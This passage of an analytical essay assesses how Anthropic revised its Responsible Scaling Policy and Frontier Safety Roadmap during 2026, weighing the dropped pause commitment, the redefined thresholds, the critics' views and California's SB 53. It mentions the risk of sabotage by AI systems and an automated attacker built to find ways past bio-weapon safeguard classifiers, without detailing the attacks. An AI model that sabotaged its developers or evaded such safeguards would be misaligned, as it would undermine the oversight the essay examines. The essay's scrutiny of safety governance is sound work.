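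Anthropic had also relaxed some requirements before. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed testing. The company had little reason to change its policy to hide a three-day delay, and it disclosed the delay itself, so the change looks like an honest attempt to fix the schedule.

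The change in May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic's ASL-3 security no longer had to stop "sophisticated insiders", who are employees who have or can request access to the systems that process a model's weights. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people getting unguarded access, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. This is plausible, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 into effect.

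### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective from 24 February, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, but it no longer promises to hold its own risks below an acceptable level or to pause if it can't. Protection against theft by the best-resourced states is now a recommendation for the industry.

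Anthropic replaced its two old thresholds for automated research with a single one, which a model meets if it could compress two years of AI progress into one year. It also dropped its promise that it would write a case for safety once a model could replace an entry-level researcher.

In return, Anthropic agreed to publish two documents. It issues a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its overall level of risk and its reasons for going ahead. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated targets that it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments".

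Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The main one is a problem of collective action. If one careful developer pauses while the rest carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. The thresholds also proved much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high either. No company acting alone could reach the strongest security level Anthropic had in mind. It could have defined the missing safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

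### Applying the tests to version 3.0

Anthropic had stated part of its reason in advance, in the escape clause about competitors with weaker safeguards. But it didn't invoke the clause. It lowered its promises based on a forecast, writing that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy covers more of the present risk in some ways and less in others. It added sabotage by AI systems that companies rely on, and the Risk Reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. The policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyber operations, which the old policy had listed for continuing assessment without a threshold. Anthropic dropped cyber operations two months before Claude Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability, and has not restored cyber-attacks as a category since.

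Anthropic had already met the ASL-3 standard but doubted it could meet the higher ones, which it said "might prove outright impossible" without collective action. Its models were also getting close to the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". The same day it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which covered part of what the threshold's required safety case would have covered. Even so, the company removed a threshold that it might soon have had to admit crossing.

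The power to approve changes lies mostly inside the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose them. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and no veto over changes to the policy. Anthropic does well at keeping the old standard public, since every version is still on its website with a list of changes.

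Together, the tests indicate that Anthropic openly lowered the standard it had set for its future models. Whether it was right to do so depends mainly on the argument about collective action.

### Is anything still binding?

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the new policy and ended with a more positive one. They describe three choices Anthropic faced. It could keep its promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that each model added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They also point out that Anthropic did not weaken any of its existing safeguards.

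Their support has limits. They think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also think the company could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for each Roadmap goal.

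They also identify a gap in the argument about collective action. Because a pause would have required a sacrifice, it would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, and it might have pushed governments to act. Anthropic counts what it would lose by pausing but gives little weight to this possible benefit. Nobody knew how large the benefit would be, because no leading developer had stopped under a public rule.

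Zvi Mowshowitz is much more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thinks the old safety levels were meant to force Anthropic to act even when acting proved expensive, or else admit that it hadn't. The new policy relies on "strong arguments" that a model is safe, and Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. He adds that the policy doesn't require anything to happen before a release. He also cites Peter Wildeford's comment that if Anthropic won't follow its own recommendations to the industry even when it is ahead, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

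Anthropic's policy requires delay in two situations, so "nothing binds" is slightly too strong. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. But Anthropic judges whether either condition holds, and Mowshowitz notices that neither covers the most likely situation, in which a close rival has weaker safeguards. The policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to wait in that case.

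Dropping the promise hasn't ruled out pauses. Amodei announced the six-week delay of November 2026 nine months after the rewrite, which is evidence against the view that Anthropic would always press on in a race. However, an outsider could not have predicted the delay from the policy, or accused Anthropic of breaking its word if it hadn't delayed.

### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in place by July, includes a log of changes to the policy. Two changes from April made it a little stronger. Anthropic made explicit that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it, and later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

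In May it rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under the old threshold, a model had to be able to "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new one, it must be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps hundreds, whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. The weapon's consequences now need only be comparable to those of COVID-19, but the model has to contribute more, so whether the threshold as a whole is easier or harder to cross depends on the model.

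The July version changed two things that matter for judging Anthropic from outside. At least 200 employees now receive the full Risk Report, instead of all staff with regular clearance. The threshold for automated research now uses two baselines. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help (a counterfactual) and twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help (a past level). If progress would have slowed to 0.8 times that past pace without AI, and AI raises it to 1.6 times, then AI has doubled the pace relative to the counterfactual. The model still doesn't cross the threshold, because progress is only 1.6 times as fast as before.

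Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress doesn't indicate. It published this reason in July, months before METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, so the reason passes the test of timing, at least as far as outsiders can tell. However, Anthropic has now defined this threshold three times in five months. Each definition may be better than the last, but a threshold that changes this often can't give outsiders much warning.

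### The record of the Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic lists every change to its Roadmap on a public page, which as of 24 November 2026 had 12 entries, dated from 2 April to 19 October. The company says it will "strive to avoid" making its goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". This is a good aim, but it concerns motive, which outsiders can't observe, so they can only compare the entries with the tests.

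The best result is for red-teaming. Anthropic wanted an internal method that would find more ways past its safeguards than the hundreds of people who try to break them for a reward. It declared the goal met in October, more than two months before its 1 January 2027 deadline. It had built an automated attacker and compared it with human submissions on eight questions, against three generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. In the 24 comparisons, the automated attacker beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the people had weeks or months.

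Chance is not a plausible explanation. Even if only the eight questions count as separate trials, a system no better than the best human would win on all of them only once in 256 attempts. But the result is narrower than the goal. It concerns one kind of misuse, and the best submission on each question doesn't represent everything a crowd finds. A system could produce the strongest single attack every time and still miss weaker flaws that several people noticed. Anthropic also built the attacker and judged the outcome. A better attacker makes models safer only if the company fixes the flaws the attacker finds.

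On 5 May, ten days before the deadline for the first phase of its security research, Anthropic moved the date to 30 September. It explained that it had shifted resources to a broad programme of security improvements, which it expected to do more good. The company was evidently going to miss the old date, but it gave its reason beforehand and left the old date on the page. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the work. One project was a prototype of its main systems under extreme security, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not given physical security the same attention. These facts fit both a sensible change of priorities and a project that was too hard. The broader programme is due in July 2027, and its results will help to show which explanation is right.

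For data retention, Anthropic had promised an internal report on how keeping more user data could improve its safeguards, followed by either a new goal or an announcement that there would be none. It finished the report in March and announced on 5 May that it would set no further goal, within the six weeks it had allowed itself, so it kept its commitment. It explained that a major project was already under way and that "other internal processes" would keep it moving. A company could give the same reason against setting any public goal, and the reason is hard to reconcile with the case for the Roadmap, which is that public goals push a company to do things that internal processes would not.

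The alignment goal is the clearest warning sign. It was due on 1 October, according to Mowshowitz's review. On 19 October Anthropic retired it "in its current form" while it considers which goals work best for alignment. Anthropic had done much of the work, such as assessing its models against its constitution, the document that sets out how they should behave. But it acknowledged testing its alignment arguments less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, because the checks had found nothing that existing reviews missed.

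Finding nothing could mean that the data was clean or that the check was weak, and planting a few faulty examples would help to show which. Anthropic gave its reason for retiring the goal only after the deadline, it had missed part of the goal, and no successor has a date. Alignment is now the only one of the Roadmap's four areas without a dated goal, although Anthropic thinks its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Its remaining commitment in that area is to publish each new constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on it. Until July, the 90 days ran from the internal update, and Anthropic described the change as a clarification. If Anthropic revised the constitution on 1 January and deployed the model on 1 May, the change would move the deadline from 1 April to 30 July.

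| Goal | Anthropic's verdict | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Policy proposals for governments | Fulfilled | Most of it, by comparing the published framework with what Anthropic promised |
| Red-teaming | Complete, ahead of time | The arithmetic, but not the attacks or the scoring |
| Security research | Broadly achieved, after a change of date | The change of date, but not the prototypes |
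| Data retention | Report complete; no further goal | That the decision came on time, but not the report |
| Alignment | Retired | The constitution and the evidence in published model reports, but not the checks on training data |

Six goals ended in this period, counting the launch of the security projects separately from their first phase. Anthropic declared four of them complete without moving a date. Its success rate is therefore four out of six on the original terms, or five out of five if a reader accepts the later date for the security research and leaves out the retired alignment goal. Readers can calculate both figures because Anthropic keeps the old entries. The wording for data retention is the same on its June and November pages, so in that case at least, Anthropic did not alter the old entry.

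### What would make revisions more trustworthy

**Outside reviewers.** Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover missed goals and changes to the Roadmap, so a reviewer of the report can also judge the revisions. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's rules, reviewers see a nearly complete copy, must have no financial interest in the company, and have 30 days to comment publicly. But a review is compulsory only if the trustees request one, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report is heavily redacted. Mowshowitz asks why Anthropic would ever go without a review, since the reports don't delay releases.

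The drawbacks are the staff time, the risk of leaks, and the need for experts who are hard to find. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, shows how few such experts there are. One of its writers has since moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers to OpenAI, and another writer to the state office that handles reports of AI incidents. These moves don't imply that the report is biased, but a rule against ties to the industry would exclude many of the people who understand the industry best.

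About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside audit of whether it followed its main procedures. This is cheaper than a full review, and the findings leave less room for argument. By design, the audit doesn't assess the substance of decisions, so an auditor could confirm that the board approved a new threshold and that Anthropic logged the change, even if the threshold was far too lax.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to review it every year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and describe the role outsiders played in them, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Brookings' *What is California's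 AI safety law* adds that regulators receive summaries every quarter.

A company can write a justification with little effort, and nobody has to find it convincing. The rule's effect also depends on how detailed the framework is, and *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail among the choices that California still has to make. A developer that promises only "appropriate testing" can halve its testing without changing its framework, and so without having to justify the reduction. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so it can revise the RSP or the Roadmap without necessarily changing the document it files under the law.

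A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for a violation is under 0.2% of annual revenue. That is too little to deter a company from breaking a promise that is expensive to keep, but it gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. The state can't easily tighten the law's definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that legislators removed the attorney general's power to update them, and a state department may only recommend changes to the legislature.

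Under the old RSP, Anthropic decided whether its own model had crossed a threshold, and if it had, the company had to pay for new safeguards or stop. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself came to see this as an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. The new policy weakens the incentive by making the consequences milder. Anthropic could instead have kept the consequences and let someone else do the measuring.

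That is the most demanding of the four safeguards. Outsiders would need access to unreleased models and to attacks that, if leaked, could help someone build a weapon. They would work more slowly than staff who know the systems, and they would depend on the company if it paid them or on politicians if a government did. Anthropic has promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and one of its new Roadmap goals is to propose, by 15 December, how to fund such evaluators and protect their independence.

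A cheaper version is to let the company measure and have an outsider repeat a sample. In the red-teaming case, an outsider could choose six of the 24 comparisons at random and run them again. If Anthropic had misjudged six of the 24, the chance that at least one of those would be in the sample is

$$1-\frac{\binom{18}{6}}{\binom{24}{6}}\approx 86\%.$$

The check would take a quarter of the work. It would catch a wrong score but not a badly chosen set of questions, and it would fail if Anthropic could predict which six the outsider would pick.
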